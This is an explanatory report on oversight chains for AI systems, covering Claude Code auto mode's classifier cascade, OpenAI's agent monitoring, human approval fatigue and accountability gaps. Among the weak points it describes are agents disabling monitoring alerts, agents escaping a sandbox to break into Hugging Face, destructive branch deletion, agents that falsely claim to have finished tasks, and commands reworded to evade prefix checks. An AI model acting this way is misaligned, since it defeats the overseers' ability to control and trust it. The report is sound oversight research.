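# Oversight systems built from monitors, evaluators and human reviewers, and who answers for their decisions

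## What is an oversight architecture, and what does it mean to answer for a decision?

An oversight architecture is the arrangement of automated and human components that check a system's decisions, together with the rules for what each component sees and can stop. Organisations build them around AI systems that rank job applicants, read medical scans, write software or determine who qualifies for a public benefit. In the simplest architecture, one person reviews every output and accepts or rejects it. Nobody can do that for thousands of outputs a day, so organisations put software between the system and the person. A program scans every output, a second model may grade the ones it flags, and staff review the cases that remain. An auditor may test a sample months later.

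Such a chain should keep bad decisions from taking effect and ensure that somebody has to explain any that get through. These two jobs can conflict, because each checker an organisation adds is another party that can blame the others. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that putting a person into the process does not by itself improve outcomes and should not be used to deflect accountability for the system's decisions.

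### The components

A monitor checks actions or outputs as they occur and flags or blocks some of them. It is usually software that checks every item but can spend little time on each. A monitor that can block can hold an action until someone reviews it, while one that only flags lets the action proceed. Some monitors work with a delay. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) describes a system that OpenAI uses for its own internal coding agents. The system reviews each session after it ends, analyses both the agent's use of tools and the model's internal reasoning, and sends suspicious sessions to people. This is too late to stop the action, but a person learns of it sooner.

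An evaluator, which may be a model or a person, judges a case or a whole system against stated criteria. Unlike a monitor, which follows a stream of activity, an evaluator works from a file. Its grade stops nothing unless a rule gives it that effect. Evaluators also test systems before launch. Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025), in *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, look at AI agents, which are systems built on language models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. They want pre-launch tests to measure the whole system on the task it will do and compare it with the human-run process it would replace.

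Human reviewers decide the cases that the rules send to them, or approve actions before they run. They know what the interface shows them, and their powers vary by office. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment list for EU institutions, has an entry for the authority to "stop the line", which means halting the entire system on suspicion of a systemic fault, without fear of reprisal. Under another entry, more than one person should independently check any decision with legal or other serious effects, such as withdrawing funds. If the checkers disagree, the case can be escalated to senior management. Escalation means passing a case to a slower, more expensive or more senior checker.

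Outside evaluators, who belong to neither the developer nor the user of a system, test it or audit its records. They do this infrequently and depend on the access that the audited organisation gives them. They usually cannot halt anything themselves. Schmitz and colleagues knew of no well-established framework for auditing agents.

### Before and after the action

Checking an action before it takes effect can prevent harm, but it delays every action checked. Checking afterwards delays nothing and allows many cases to be reviewed together, but it can only repair harm. In *Challenges of Human Oversight*, edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg describes the options: human approval of each output, monitoring with the power to intervene, correction of individual results, a stop button, and human review after somebody contests a result. Any of these may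 cover every output or only a sample. The law may always require some of them, and require others only when an affected person asks.

The EDPS puts most weight on real-time oversight because it lets a person intervene before the output takes effect. That makes sense for errors that are visible in a single case, but some errors cannot be seen that way.

In 2026, for example, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development began applying a new law that required many beneficiaries to confirm their circumstances every year. Otago Daily Times' *Review into benefit botch-up finds payment errors of $2.5m* reports from a government review that the ministry wrongly suspended more than 30,000 payments. Over half of them, 16,720, were winter energy payments to pensioners and veterans, which the officials preparing the law had not thought to exempt. A staff member raised the problem on 30 April, and staff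 and clients kept raising it for three months. They were told that the system was operating as the legislation intended, which was technically correct. A reviewer who checked any one of these suspensions against the rule beforehand would have had to approve it. Somebody had to look across the cases and consider the law's purpose to see the fault.

Public offices seem more used to approving a system before launch than to checking its actions one by one. Schmitz and colleagues interviewed six German officials at six agencies, where data-protection and security units held real power, up to a veto over projects. The units used that power at set events, such as a new project or a new kind of data, and oversight did not generally continue after approval. The interviews cannot show how common this is, because there were only six participants, recruited through a course that one of the researchers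 coordinated. But an agent acts all day long, so a unit that meets only for each new project will miss nearly all of its actions.

### The Dagstuhl framework

In the summer of 2025, a group of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers met for a week at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to work out what human oversight consists of. The question was practical because the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as a deliberate human activity meant to sufficiently mitigate the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. It requires one or more people to monitor the system's operation and output, and to intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective to the extent that it makes harms less likely and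 less severe.

Their framework has two layers. The task layer contains the task, the AI system, any people who do the task with it, and the organisation's rules and procedures. The oversight layer contains the staff who watch this work, their own goals, any technology that helps them, and the organisation around them. In the group's radiology example, the task layer contains a tool that marks suspected bleeding on head scans and the clinicians who read the scans with it. The oversight layer contains a senior radiologist who audits diagnoses and a safety officer who watches for drift, the gradual loss of accuracy as conditions change.

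Gaube and colleagues divide the oversight layer into at least three kinds of oversight. Real-time oversight halts, changes or overrides individual outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight often uses aggregate data, over days or weeks, and its remedies are retraining, redesign or a change in how people do the task. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, a hospital's compliance officer might order retraining in response to patient reports.

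They also distinguish architecture from process. As they use the terms, architecture is the static set of parts, and process is the flow of information among them. The process runs in a loop in which overseers monitor, assess the risk, decide, intervene, and then monitor the result. The distinction is useful partly because the parts are roles, not individuals. A radiologist who corrects the tool's report is both a user and an overseer, and a staff list would not show this. The distinction is also useful because an office can have all the parts and still fail when no information passes between them. At the New Zealand ministry, frontline staff noticed the problem and senior leaders had the power to act on it, but the news took fifteen weeks to reach those leaders, from 30 April to 13 August.

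Automated checkers fit the framework poorly. It defines oversight as a human activity and treats automated checkers as optional technology that supports the overseer. But a model that grades flagged cases and closes most of them without a person looking is doing more than supporting the overseer. Such chains need the wider notion of an oversight architecture, in which a model can itself be a checker.

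The evidence for the framework is also thin so far. The group filled in a template for four fields: hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. This can show that the template raises good questions, but not that oversight designed with it reduces harm. In the hiring case, for example, the exercise raised a question about the risk that responsibility would be divided between two designated overseers so that neither clearly held it.

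### Accountability and its neighbours

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, treats accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor owes an account. The forum can be a superior, a court, a parliament, an audit office or a journalist. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens considers the possibility of consequences essential, even if none are imposed, because without it the actor is only providing information. The consequences can be as informal as bad publicity. They can also come from someone other than the forum, as when an ombudsman exposes mismanagement and leaves it to parliament to put pressure on the minister.

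The New Zealand Parliament went through these stages in August 2026. The Otago Daily Times' *Another bungle over benefits* reports that the opposition MP Ricardo Menéndez March asked the social development minister, Louise Upston, whether the mandatory reviews had wrongly cut any main benefits. She answered no. Asked later whether delays in processing had cut any, she answered "Possibly." Menéndez March said that she should either explain how many people had lost benefits or resign. The exchange had an actor, a forum, questions, a judgement and a threatened consequence, but it lacked the facts. The ministry could not say how many people it had affected, because the information was in individual client files. The later review put the number of suspended main benefits at 2,460.

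Bovens counts accountability as one form of control among several, although much writing on oversight treats the two as the same. Orders, budgets and laws also control conduct, but without requiring anyone to justify their actions. Most of what an oversight architecture does is control of this kind. A monitor that blocks a payment, for example, controls the outcome without anyone having explained the decision. Publishing the logs would not by itself create accountability, which also requires a particular forum to take up the information and ask questions about it.

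Four other ideas are closely related. Causal contribution is the factual question of whether a part of the system, human or software, helped bring about the outcome. Moral responsibility concerns whether someone deserves blame or credit, which on the usual view requires that they knew what was happening and had some control over it. Legal liability is whatever a legal rule imposes on a party, such as a duty to pay damages, and some rules impose it without fault. Answerability is the duty to give reasons for what happened, and it can also apply without fault. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* treats answerability as the first step of the accountability relationship, before any debate or sanction.

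In the Dagstuhl report, Markus Langer and the philosopher Sarah Sterz argue that overseers are effective only if they have sufficient control over the system, access to the relevant facts, and intentions that fit the role. They consider this equivalent to being morally responsible and having fitting intentions. If they are right, it would be unfair to blame a reviewer for missing an error they lacked the time or information to catch.

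### An invented benefits office

Suppose a benefits office uses an AI agent that reads claimants' files and tax records and proposes 10,000 payment suspensions a week. One in twenty, or 500 a week, is wrong. If nobody checked, there would be 26,000 wrongful suspensions a year, somewhat fewer than New Zealand's real total.

A monitor checks each proposed suspension, and those it does not flag take effect at once. An evaluator, here a second model, grades the flagged ones. Those it grades sound go ahead, those it grades unsound lapse, and the hard ones go to a caseworker, who decides. An auditor later samples the suspensions that took effect without a caseworker.

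This example of a wrongful suspension is also invented. An employer pays a claimant three months of back wages in a single sum. The agent treats the sum as her monthly salary and proposes to suspend her benefit. The monitor flags the proposal because the figure is far above those for earlier months. The evaluator finds the payment in the tax record, cannot tell whether it will recur, and grades the case as hard, with a note that the tax record confirms the income. The caseworker has a long queue. Her screen shows the agent's reason, the flag and the note, and she confirms the suspension.

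The claimant asks who decided the case. The company that supplied the agent says the agent only makes proposals. The unit that runs the monitor says the monitor flagged the case, which is all it has the power to do. The contractor that runs the evaluator says the evaluator sent the case to a human because the case was doubtful. The caseworker says she confirmed what the system had already checked twice, using the facts it gave her. All four accounts are true, or nearly so, and each party attributes the decision to someone else. The auditor can't settle the question, because the audit sample excludes every case that a caseworker has decided.

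The caseworker's reply looks the weakest because the rules gave her the decision, but how weak it is depends on whether she had the time, information and authority to refuse. The EDPS holds that when an operator accepts an output mainly because an automated system produced it, the process is in effect automated. If that happened here, the case may be what philosophers call a responsibility gap, a harm for which no one seems to meet the conditions for being responsible. Bovens describes the same difficulty from the forum's side and calls it the problem of many hands, in which outsiders can hardly work out who contributed what.

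It is realistic to spread the chain over a supplier, an internal unit, a contractor and a caseworker. Schmitz and colleagues note that even an agent for customer queries requires the IT, customer service and business intelligence units to coordinate, and they count assigning responsibility across such units among the main difficulties of using agents in government.

The claimant's case raises three questions, and a good answer to one does not settle the others. The first is how well the structure catches errors, which depends on how many of the 500 wrong suspensions get through and how many of the 9,500 sound ones it delays. The second is whether the claimant or a court can find anyone who has to answer for the error that got through. The third is whether the structure responds to the people it affects, so that her complaint restores the payment and also changes something for the next person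 who receives back pay.

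## How does a case pass from monitor to evaluator to human reviewer?

The route each case takes determines how many of the benefits office's 500 wrong suspensions get through. Like most oversight systems, the office's chain is a cascade, in which each checker examines only the cases that the previous one passed on. The first checker has to use few resources per case because it examines every case, and any case it clears never reaches the better checkers.

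### The arithmetic of a cascade

Take a cascade of two stages that blocks an action only if both stages flag it. Stage one has a catch rate c₁, the share of bad actions it flags, and a false-alarm rate f₁. Stage two receives only flagged actions. Among the bad actions it receives, it flags a share c₂, and among the acceptable ones a share f₂. For the whole cascade:

- catch rate = c₁ × c₂
- false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂
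- miss rate = 1 − (c₁ × c₂)

An extra stage reduces false alarms, but unless it is perfect, the system also catches less. A cascade can never catch more than its first stage does. If the second checker instead examined every action and could block actions on its own, there would be fewer misses but more false alarms.

The stage-two rates are conditional, so they apply only to actions that stage one has already flagged. The acceptable actions in that group look dangerous, so stage two will probably flag a larger share of them than of acceptable actions in ordinary traffic. Testing both stages on ordinary traffic and multiplying their rates would then underestimate false alarms. It can also underestimate the catch rate, because the bad actions that stage one misses may be the ones that stage two would also have missed.

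In the invented benefits office, suppose the monitor flags 90% of the 500 wrong suspensions and 20% of the 9,500 sound ones. The evaluator then receives 450 wrong suspensions and 1,900 sound ones. Suppose it holds back 80% of the wrong ones and 10% of the sound ones, and all of these go to a caseworker. She receives 550 cases, of which 360 are wrong suspensions.

The monitor flags 90% of wrong suspensions and the evaluator catches 80% of those, so together they catch 72%. Of 500 wrong suspensions, the monitor misses 50 and the evaluator clears another 90. These 140 take effect before any person has looked at them, so even a caseworker who never made a mistake could not stop them.

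### Claude Code's auto mode

The AI developer Anthropic has published the design and error rates of such a cascade, the auto mode of its coding agent, Claude Code. Claude Code edits files and runs commands on a user's computer, and it used to ask for approval before doing so. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests and over time stopped paying close attention to them. In a later Anthropic study of 1,053 paid testers, most approved a plainly dangerous command. Auto mode hands most approvals to a classifier, here a language model that decides whether an action may run.

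In the March 2026 design, many actions never reached the classifier. Claude Code immediately ran any tool on an allow-list of tools that cannot change anything, such as those for reading and searching files. Users could also add rules to always allow certain commands. Auto mode suspended the broadest of these rules, such as permission to run any shell command or any Python script, because they would have let the most damaging commands skip the classifier.

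Edits to files inside the project folder also went ahead unchecked. Programmers normally keep a project under version control, which records every change, so they can review edits later. Later review suits edits because they are easy to undo.

Everything else went to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project. Stage one, instructed to "err on the side of blocking", output a single word, yes or no. If it flagged the action, stage two examined the same material, reasoning step by step before deciding. Only the final instruction differed between the stages, so stage two could reuse most of stage one's computation.

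The classifier compared the action with more than twenty block rules, then with a list of exceptions, and then with what the user had authorised. The rules covered actions such as destroying data, sending it outside the organisation and switching off logs. In an example from Anthropic's own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project), and the agent began deleting branches on the shared server. Auto mode would block this because the deletion was irreversible and the user may have meant only the local copies.

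Anthropic withheld the agent's own messages and its tool results from the classifier. An agent can argue persuasively that an action is safe, and Anthropic wanted the classifier to judge what the agent did rather than what it said. It withheld tool results because prompt injection usually enters through them, when an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file to hijack the agent. A separate program scanned the results for such instructions and attached a warning for the agent when it found any.

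Without the agent's messages and the tool results, the classifier could not determine whether an agent that cancelled a job by its number had looked the number up or made it up. But when Anthropic included them, the classifier did worse on its test set of dangerous actions. A version that received only the agent's commands missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for. Anthropic settled on giving the classifier the commands and the user's messages.

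Claude Code users can also set the agent a goal, and a small model then judges whether the agent has met it. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) explains that this evaluator runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what the agent has put into the conversation. A goal such as passing all the tests in a folder works well, because the test output appears in the conversation. "Finish the project" works badly, because the agent can satisfy it by claiming to have finished.

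Auto mode also ran checks when one agent passed work to another. A Claude Code agent can start a second agent, called a subagent, to handle part of a task. The first agent's instruction looked like a user request to the classifier monitoring the subagent, so everything in it seemed authorised. The classifier therefore checked the task before the handover, while it could still compare the task with what the user had said, and could refuse the task. It checked again when the subagent finished, in case something the subagent had read had hijacked it, but this second check could only add a warning to the results.

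When an action was blocked, the agent received the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way rather than work around the block. Claude Code stopped the agent and turned to the user only after 3 refusals in a row or 20 in a session. If no user was present, it ended the session. Most false alarms therefore required only one retry, but a persistent agent also got several attempts.

### What the March figures mean

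Anthropic measured the classifier's false-alarm rates on its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. It measured the miss rates on real actions in which the agent went beyond what the user wanted, and on artificial attempts to leak data.

| | Stage one alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms, 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses, 52 real dangerous actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses, 1,000 artificial data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

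Anthropic did not list stage two's performance separately, but it can be calculated with the cascade formula. Stage one caught 93.4% of the real dangerous actions, and the full pipeline caught 83%. Dividing 83 by 93.4 gives 0.89, so stage two cleared about 11% of the dangerous actions that stage one had caught. It also cleared about 95% of the false alarms. On the artificial leaks, by the same calculation, it cleared about 4% of what stage one had caught.

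The 17% is much less certain than the 0.4%. It corresponds to 9 misses out of 52, so its 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The derived 11% is rougher still, because 6.6% of 52 is not a whole number of actions. If stage one missed three actions, stage two released six of the 49 it received (about 12%); if stage one missed four, stage two released five of 48 (about 10%).

The true miss rate could also be higher, for two reasons. The 52 actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set contains no dangerous action that everyone overlooked. Anthropic also used the set to tune stage one and to compare designs, and a system usually does better on the cases it was tuned on than on new ones.

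How useful the alarms are depends on the base rate, the share of all actions that are dangerous. Suppose 10 actions in 10,000 are dangerous. Stage one alone would catch 9 of them and raise about 850 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 90 would be real. The full pipeline would catch 8 and raise about 40 false alarms, so roughly one alarm in six would be real. At a minute per alarm, a person would need over 14 hours to review the alarms from stage one alone and less than an hour to review those from the full pipeline. If only 1 action in 10,000 were dangerous, even the full pipeline would raise about 50 false alarms for every dangerous action it caught.

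These rates are per action, and a session contains many actions, so they are a poor guide to how often a long session ends badly. If an agent made three dangerous attempts and each had an independent 17% chance of getting through, at least one would get through 43% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, because the classifier will often judge similar commands alike, and Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds a safer way after a refusal.

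In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly counted the user's request as consent. For example, it might treat a request to clean up a proposed code change as permission for a force-push, a command that overwrites the shared history, even though the user hadn't mentioned one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions but found no version that did more good than harm. It considered auto mode a large improvement for people who had been running the agent with no checks, but arguably worse for anyone who had been reviewing each action carefully.

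Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the classifier now receives some facts about the surroundings, such as whether a command would discard unsaved work and whether the destination for some code is public. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, had written artificial attacks to find the classifier's weak points, and the miss rate on such attacks fell from 12% to 7% after the changes. Part of the test used attacks that Anthropic had never seen, which makes it better evidence than the March figures in that respect. But Apollo designed the attacks to be malicious, so the 7% doesn't measure how often the classifier misses a well-meaning agent's mistakes and does not replace the 17%. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans.

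### OpenAI's monitoring of its own agents

In March 2026, OpenAI said it was monitoring 99.9% of the traffic from the coding agents its own staff use. The rest came mainly from unusual or local set-ups. GPT-5.4 Thinking, one of the company's most capable models at the time, reviewed sessions after they finished. More serious cases went to a person within 30 minutes. Tens of millions of sessions had produced about 1,000 escalations, or at most one in 10,000.

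Auto mode could block an action but received little information, whereas OpenAI's monitor received everything, including the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it acts), but could not block any actions. Anthropic regards the two methods as complementary. A check on actions may catch an agent that hides its intentions, and reading an agent's reasoning may reveal a problem when its actions look harmless.

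An escalation rate of one in 10,000 makes human review manageable, but the rate could be low because bad sessions are rare or because the monitor misses most of them. As evidence that the monitor wasn't missing most bad sessions, OpenAI said it had flagged everything employees reported on their own, as well as things they hadn't reported. monika_j, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, called employee reports "a pretty low bar" and asked how OpenAI tested the monitor against attacks designed to evade it.

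The objection is a good one because employees report only what they notice, so behaviour subtle enough to escape both them and the monitor appears on neither list. Even for noticeable behaviour, the test is weak if there are few reports. If employees reported 30 cases and the monitor flagged all 30, its true miss rate for such cases could still be almost 10%.

The OpenAI researcher who had announced the system replied that an agent would first have to plan such an attack, and that the monitor would probably detect the planning because current models seem unable to control what appears in their chain of thought. He added that testing the monitor with deliberate attacks was a high priority. His argument applies only to agents whose reasoning the monitor receives. According to Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, OpenAI disclosed in October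 that agents had weakened an internal monitoring system and switched off some of its alerts during two coding tasks.

By then OpenAI had changed much of the system. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor introduced for a model that works alone for long periods. The monitor follows the whole session and can pause it. After pausing a session, it alerts the user, who knows the task best but also wants it finished. The user then decides whether the agent may continue.

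A larger change followed an incident in July 2026. OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) acknowledges that the earlier monitoring had not covered every use of models with tools. OpenAI had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest, such as staff use of its newest models.

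It now requires monitoring whenever it trains or evaluates its stronger models with tools. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In the invented benefits office, by contrast, a case that nobody has time to resolve tends to go through.

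By October the cascade had four automated layers and a human response, according to OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). The layer that is cheapest to run is a set of activation probes, small classifiers that look for warning patterns in a model's internal activity. Above it are a reviewer model, an investigative agent and a further automated investigation. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* explains that the reviewer reads an agent's recent reasoning and use of tools. The investigative agent reconstructs the sequence of events and can run code to examine the evidence.

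OpenAI also sends the next layer a random 5% of the activity that the probes clear. This barely raises the catch rate, but it lets the company estimate how many bad cases the probes miss, since each one in the sample represents about twenty. If the sample contained none, OpenAI could be 95% confident that the probes had missed fewer than about 60. The estimate works only for behaviour that the later layers can recognise. Internal traffic from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, skips the probes and goes straight to the reviewer, as do the largest training runs.

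Reviews also happen sooner than in March. For Codex and the largest training runs, the reviewer works after each turn rather than after the whole session, and OpenAI is moving towards intervals of at most 30 minutes. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September case in which a model in training reached the live internet through a configuration error. The system flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began looking at the alert three minutes later.

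OpenAI also replayed the records of the July Hugging Face incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The September case is stronger evidence, because OpenAI had already studied the July incident when it built the system.

Monitoring still does not cover all agent traffic. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study AI risks, tested OpenAI's monitoring from inside the company. Cross (2026), in *Red Team Finds Gaps in OpenAI's Agent Monitoring*, reports that 99.2% of internal Codex traffic was eligible for monitoring. METR estimated only 75% to 94% for agents that staff ran on OpenAI's stronger models through its programming interface. The March figure of 99.9% covered only coding agents, so these numbers do not show that coverage fell, but they do show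 that the percentage depends heavily on which traffic a company counts.

### What logging and monitoring cost

Checking an action in a three-stage cascade uses, on average, k₁ + p₁k₂ + p₁p₂k₃ units of resources, where k₁, k₂ and k₃ are the units each stage's check uses, p₁ is the share of actions that stage one flags, and p₂ is the share of those that stage two also flags. Suppose a quick check uses one unit and flags 8.6% of actions, as stage one of auto mode would in the worked example, and a careful check uses 20 units. Checking every action carefully would use 20 units per action, while the first two stages of the cascade would use an average of 2.7.

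Actual savings can be larger. *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the computing overhead of another set of classifiers, which look for forbidden content in a model's output, from 23% to about 1%. Anthropic ran a light check on all traffic and a heavier analysis only on the small share that the check flagged.

OpenAI's internal monitoring adds far more computing overhead than auto mode. In August OpenAI estimated that the monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. This may be because so much of the traffic bypasses the layer that uses the least computing power. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company will not pass the cost on to customers and has not disclosed what share of its computing it monitors,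 so outsiders cannot work out the total. Anthropic stopped charging for auto mode on most plans in August.

Keeping records also costs money. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a bank whose agents verify new clients' identities and credit histories. Storing and processing every model call, reasoning step and tool use would be impractical, and several companies hold the data and do not share it. Srikumar and Nguyen recommend logging selectively and monitoring high-stakes uses most heavily. They point out that network security teams faced a similar problem and turned to sampling, for example by recording one data packet in a thousand. Sampling works well for estimating how often something goes wrong, but it would not help the claimant in the invented office, who needs the record of her own case.

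Human reviewers are usually the most expensive part of the system. If each case takes ten minutes, the invented office's 550 cases need about 92 hours a week, or two to three full-time caseworkers. Without the evaluator, all 2,350 flagged cases would go to caseworkers, and the office would need ten or eleven. Staff also burn out. Srikumar and Nguyen cite a burnout rate of 71% among security analysts, who face thousands of alerts a day, many of them false.

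### Who chooses the thresholds

A threshold is the level of suspicion at which a checker flags a case. For an activation probe, it can be a number. In auto mode, it depends mostly on the wording of the instructions and rules, so it is harder to see that someone chose it.

Whoever chooses a threshold also decides how to trade misses against false alarms. In the example with 10 dangerous actions in 10,000, adding stage two avoids about 810 false alarms and lets roughly one more dangerous action through. This is worthwhile only if one such action does less harm than about 780 false alarms, which may well be true when a false alarm leads only to a single retry. The number of false alarms avoided per additional miss also depends on how common dangerous actions are. If there were 100 in 10,000, it would be only 77.

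Anthropic sets the default rules for auto mode and changes them over time. In March, the defaults blocked the agent from pushing code directly to a project's main branch. Anthropic's current configuration guide lists this as allowed in the repository where the agent is working. Organisations and individual developers can add their own rules in ordinary language. Some rules block an action unconditionally, while others allow it if an exception applies or the user explicitly requests it.

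A developer's exception can override an organisation's weaker kind of rule. An administrator who wants a firm limit has to set it in the permission system, which acts before the classifier and which developers cannot override. Users can also require a human decision for particular commands. This check matches the beginning of the command, so the agent might not trigger it if it writes the same command another way.

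OpenAI builds its agents and also sets the thresholds for monitoring them. It made the first version of its July monitor deliberately conservative, then tuned it to interrupt staff less often, which it says did not weaken the safeguards. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that other companies choose what to monitor based on their engineering budgets, when they should choose based on the risk of each use.

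The invented office faces the same choice when it decides whether to pay for the evaluator. Each week the evaluator saves caseworkers from reviewing 1,710 sound cases, but it also lets through 90 wrongful suspensions that they might have caught. For each claimant whose benefit is wrongly suspended, the office avoids 19 unnecessary reviews, which at ten minutes each would take a caseworker a little over three hours. Its managers may never have considered the choice in these terms, and the claimants, who might reasonably want a say in it, have probably never heard of the evaluator.

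## How much do human reviewers catch?

In the hypothetical benefits office, 360 wrong suspensions a week reach a caseworker, and the office relies on her to stop them. How many she stops depends on how well a person can check a machine's work all day. Some of the most detailed recent measurements of this come from software development, where people approve the actions of coding agents and review the code the agents write.

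### Anthropic's planted command

Anthropic published an experiment comparing the classifier with human reviewers in August 2026, when it announced that auto mode would become the default. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a plainly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

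The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while the classifier blocked 937 (89%). The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They blocked about 17% of the commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Tiredness is the obvious explanation for the decline, but the testers who got through more than 50 prompts may simply have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start. Anthropic's published figures do not separate the two explanations.

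### What the person adds

Anthropic also reported that the classifier caught the command 800 times when the tester missed it, and the tester caught it 6 times when the classifier missed it. The other numbers follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

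If either the classifier or a person could stop a command, they would stop 943, or 89.6%. Adding a person therefore raises the classifier's catch rate by about half a percentage point.

The testers caught 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their chance of blocking a command had been the same whatever the classifier did, they would have caught about 16 of the 116. They probably did worse on the commands it missed because some dangerous commands look harmless to both people and the classifier. If each session counts as a separate trial, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. But Anthropic does not say how many different commands it planted, and the evidence is weaker if a few of them account for most of the 116 misses.

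The 89.6% also holds only if the person can add refusals but not overturn them. If reviewers could instead release commands the classifier had blocked, and behaved as the testers did in the experiment, they would release 800 of the 937, and the catch rate would fall to 13%. That is too pessimistic, since someone who knew the classifier had blocked a command would presumably look harder. Still, the caseworker in the benefits office is in this position. She makes the final decision on cases that the monitor and the evaluator have already stopped, so any wrong suspension she confirms goes ahead even though they had stopped it.

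### How far the result applies

Anthropic sells the product that won the comparison. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command destroyed something, which could have made them careless. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which usually makes people more careful.

The setting also removed an advantage that real users have. A developer on a real project knows what she asked for, so she would notice some cases where the classifier wrongly treats her request as consent. That knowledge is of little use to a paid tester with an assigned task and a plainly dangerous command.

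Anthropic gave no false-alarm rate for either side of the experiment. A checker that blocked everything would have had a 100% catch rate, so the catch rate alone can't show which checker is better. The March version of auto mode blocked only 0.4% of ordinary actions, so the classifier probably didn't get its higher catch rate by blocking indiscriminately.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June 2026 that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious the harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may also have been doing different kinds of work. The percentages describe only flagged sessions.

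Anthropic still advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems that serve live users. This is good advice if people take more care when more is at stake, but Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, found some evidence that they don't. Of the 203 developers they surveyed, 65 worked on systems whose failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm. For six of seven types of action, these developers reported approving agent actions without close review more often than the others. The survey participants were volunteers describing their own habits, so the results cannot show how many dangerous actions anyone let through.

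### Approval fatigue and automation bias

Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes from answering many similar requests, until the reviewer barely reads them. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong, and it may affect reviewers who do read the request. Sending people fewer requests should reduce fatigue but may not reduce automation bias.

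By August, Claude Code users were approving 97% of permission prompts. This doesn't prove inattention, because a careful reviewer would also approve nearly everything if nearly everything were safe. Users' settings are better evidence of how closely they review. In June, almost half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule to approve some shell commands automatically, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

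Even an attentive person can't judge a request that doesn't show what the agent will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, lists user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without asking. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. The reports include only cases where something went wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often review succeeds.

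People who are careful in one kind of review are not necessarily careful in another. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who closely reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. This second difference remained after the researchers adjusted for how much and how long people had used agents. The adjustment matters because heavier users may both hear of more problems and approve more requests.

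What people are asked to judge seems to affect how often they object. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans but only 3% of single permission prompts. A plan describes in ordinary language what the agent intends to do, so the user can compare it with what she wanted. But people may also reject a plan because they prefer another approach, and Anthropic planted dangerous commands but no dangerous plans. The 39% rejection rate therefore shows that users engage with plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad ones they catch.

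### Confidence and detection

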